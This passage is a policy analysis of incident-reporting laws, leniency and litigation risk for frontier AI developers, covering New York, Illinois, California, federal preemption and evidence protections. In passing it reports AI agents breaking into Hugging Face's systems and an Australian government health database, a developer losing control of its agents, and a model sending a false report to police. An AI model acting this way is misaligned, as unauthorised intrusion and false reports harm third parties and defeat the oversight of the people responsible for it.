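Two more states will begin to regulate frontier developers on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. The state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, while developers send incident reports to an office in New York's financial regulator.

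Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither law appears to give credit for self-reporting, although their enforcers can presumably settle for less than the maximum penalty.

From January, developers will often have to report an incident to New York before California, because California's SB 53 allows 15 days, longer than New York does. A developer may therefore have already given New York the facts by the time it considers an offer from California's attorney general, which would not bind New York. New York also sets a higher maximum penalty for later violations, so a developer that accepts a formal finding against it in a minor case could pay three times as much for the next one. It would therefore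 want any settlement to avoid such a finding.

The audits in Illinois could have the opposite effect. If they raised the chance of discovery from one in five to one in two, a developer would need relief from 50 percent of its exposure instead of 80 percent, and offers from other authorities would become more attractive.

SB 53 does not clearly allow California to share developers' reports with other states, and the EU has no obvious reason to share its reports with them. But New York and Illinois can subpoena a developer's documents, including its copies of reports to other governments. Attorneys general in states without a frontier AI statute can still use ordinary consumer law. On the day of the FTC's subpoenas, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

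### Private lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, using its data and introducing a "computer contaminant". OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

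LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from using the most obvious defence, that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. In another case, a developer's own report could settle whether the company acted knowingly, because it would show when the engineers first noticed what the model was doing.

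The computer crime law gives a private claim only to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, so LASST may struggle to show that it can sue. Hugging Face, as the victim, would have less difficulty. For a developer weighing disclosure, the main private lawsuit risk is therefore a claim by the victim, which the victim cannot bring without knowing who attacked it.

Four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits allege five practices are unlawful, among them self-improving AI systems and the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

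The nonprofits do not ask for damages, but a freeze could cost a developer far more than a fine. If a developer with a turnover of €30 billion lost a tenth of its sales, the loss would be €3 billion, more than three times its maximum EU fine. A judge probably will not halt research at five companies on such a new legal theory. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property of their own, although California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice.

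The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits draws part of its evidence from disclosed incidents. It cites the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police. It also quotes the companies' executives and the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A ban on using incident reports as evidence would not exclude such statements, because the companies made them publicly.

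Plaintiffs can also ask a court to make a developer produce its copy of a report it sent to California's government. American courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind those courts.

Cartel cases leave it uncertain whether US courts would order AI developers to hand over reports they made to the European Commission. In 2002 a federal court in Washington ordered vitamin makers to hand over what they had submitted to foreign competition authorities, including the Commission. In 2007 a federal court in California refused to order this in a case about rubber chemicals, partly out of respect for the Commission's leniency programme. The Commission lets cartel members confess orally so that they have no document to produce, but AI developers file their incident reports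 in writing, with a root cause analysis, so they would have a document that plaintiffs could request.

Even if a report stays out of court files, another enforcer can make it public. The California Attorney General's complaint includes what OpenAI admitted to him about losing control of its agents, so any private plaintiff can now read it.

### How far federal law could override a state's promise

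In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force must persuade judges that a law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. Congress could override state laws directly. The FRONTIER Act would do so in three areas, but it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

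The next Congress may want a different deal. The Democrats who won control in November stress the need to regulate AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They may still agree to override state laws, but probably in exchange for federal duties and penalties.

Such a law would not undo a settlement that a developer had already signed with California, but it could make the settlement less useful by replacing the state with a new federal enforcer. If Congress overrode only SB 53 and left general consumer law in place, the attorney general could still offer to waive the larger penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

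The possibility that Congress will override the state law already weakens the state's offer, because a developer that expects the law to disappear will wait. In the earlier example of a single $1 million penalty under SB 53, immunity was worth accepting only if collateral exposure was below $250,000. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that Congress will cancel the penalty before the state can collect it, that limit falls to $125,000.

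### Who can forgive what

| Authority or claimant | Main sanction | Power to forgive | Whom a promise binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for large providers | Broad discretion, but no leniency policy for AI | The Commission |
| California's attorney general | $1 million per violation of SB 53; $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law | Can decline to sue, or settle | The attorney general, and local prosecutors if they sign or a judgment stops them |
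| CAISI | None | None | Nobody |
| FTC | An order, then over $50,000 per breach of it | Can close a case or settle | The FTC |
| Justice Department | Criminal charges and fines | Published policy of declining to prosecute | Federal prosecutors |
| New York and Illinois | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Can settle, with no known credit for self-reporting | The state that makes the promise |
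| Private plaintiffs | Damages, or an order to stop a practice | Can settle their own claims | Those who sign |

### Leniency from several authorities at once

In a hypothetical case, a developer faces $160 million in penalties and private claims. Authorities acting together could offer leniency on the $100 million in penalties: $50 million in California, $30 million in other states and $20 million from federal agencies. The other $60 million is in private claims.

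| Who grants relief to a developer that discloses | Share of exposure removed | Chance of discovery needed for disclosure to pay |
|---|---|---|
| California | 31% | Above 69% |
| California and the other states | 50% | Above 50% |
| All the states and the federal agencies | 62.5% | Above 37.5% |
| All of these, plus a law halving private claims | 81% | Above 19% |

A developer with a one-in-five chance of discovery would disclose only in the last case. The authorities cannot bring about that case by themselves, because they do not control the private claims.

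Enforcers already coordinate to some extent when they divide up payments. When several authorities punish the same misconduct, the Department of Justice's policy is that it may take account of compensation another authority has collected. This protects a company from paying twice, but only after the event, so it is mitigation rather than leniency. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois could go further by agreeing in advance to honour reductions granted by one another. They would first need to settle on common conditions, and each might fear having to reduce penalties because a colleague was more forgiving.

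Federal agencies could agree among themselves more easily, since the president can direct the Justice Department and has considerable influence over the FTC. American agencies and the European Commission cannot bind each other. At most, they could promise to consider each other's penalty reductions and not to pass on a developer's report without the developer's consent.

A single filing would help a developer prove to several authorities that it came forward before an investigation began. Under EU law, a company that applies to the Commission for cartel leniency can also send short summary applications to national authorities, which hold its place in the queue while the Commission leads the case. A developer would not be competing for a place, but it could similarly file one form giving its name, the model and the date of discovery. Each participating authority would treat the filing date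 as the date of disclosure, and the full account would follow within, say, 30 days.

This would spare developers from guessing whom to tell first. The Justice Department would have to count the filing as voluntary disclosure to itself, which it could do by amending its policy. The form should contain no confession, because the developer would send it before knowing every authority's terms. To meet New York's deadline, the form would also have to arrive within 72 hours, when the developer may know little more than that something has gone wrong.

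### Laws that limit how anyone may use a report

Only a legislature can protect a developer from enforcers and plaintiffs who are not bound by a promise of leniency. The nearest American model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks to CISA. Under the Act, courts cannot admit a company's report as evidence, or any drafts and other documents created solely to prepare it. Plaintiffs cannot obtain these documents in a lawsuit either. Reporting also does not waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret.

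The Act does not protect other evidence. If Congress copied it for AI, a court could not admit Larkfield's report, but a plaintiff could still obtain the engineers' messages from March and whatever logs survived. The Act also gives less protection to a company that fails to make a required report, because CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it.

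The ban on regulatory use has a gap because it covers information obtained "solely" through a report. An official who reads Larkfield's report knows which messages to ask for, and once the official has them, the case no longer rests solely on the report. Arlen and Kraakman thought no company would trust this arrangement.

Criminal law has a stronger version of this protection. When American prosecutors force a witness to testify under immunity, they cannot use the testimony or anything derived from it against that witness, and in any later prosecution they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because prosecutors had not shown that their witnesses were unaffected by his televised testimony to Congress. A similar rule for AI reports would make the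 promise believable, but it could make a developer that reported almost impossible to punish. Lawmakers might therefore reserve it for developers that report promptly and stop using the model.

### What victims would lose

People harmed by an AI model often depend on its developer for evidence. Hugging Face could study its own servers, but only OpenAI had the records of what its agents did inside the test environment and what its staff knew. A law that kept such information from victims could prevent them from proving the developer was at fault, even if they could prove they were injured. Companies might also abuse the law by putting damaging facts into a protected report and then treating every related document as part of that report.

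Defenders of protection can reply that developers may not report without it, so victims lose nothing they would otherwise have had. This argument is convincing when a developer would have stayed silent, but much weaker when the law already requires a report or the company would have disclosed anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in some cases.

A better approach is to shield the developer's report from disclosure while letting victims seek the underlying evidence. The EU did this for cartels in 2014, with a directive that forbids national courts from ordering disclosure of a leniency statement but lets victims seek documents that existed before the investigation. Courts had previously decided case by case whether victims could see a statement, so applicants could not predict the outcome. For AI, this approach would require developers to preserve logs, test settings and the original model so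 that the evidence still exists when victims seek it.

Under American antitrust law, cartel members normally owe three times the damage that the whole cartel caused. Under a 2004 law, a company with leniency owes only the actual damage from its own sales, provided it helps the victims with their claims against the other members. A lone developer has no fellow defendants whom it could help victims sue, and most claims over a hacked computer do not carry triple damages. But lawmakers could cap punitive damages for a developer that promptly tells the victim what happened, hands over the relevant logs and pays for the actual loss.

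Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems and alerted OpenAI, according to Bonta's complaint. If an attack were harder to detect, many victims would never learn that an AI model was responsible. Requiring the developer to notify them would help them more than letting them read its report in court, so a law that limits the use of reports should protect only developers that notify victims.
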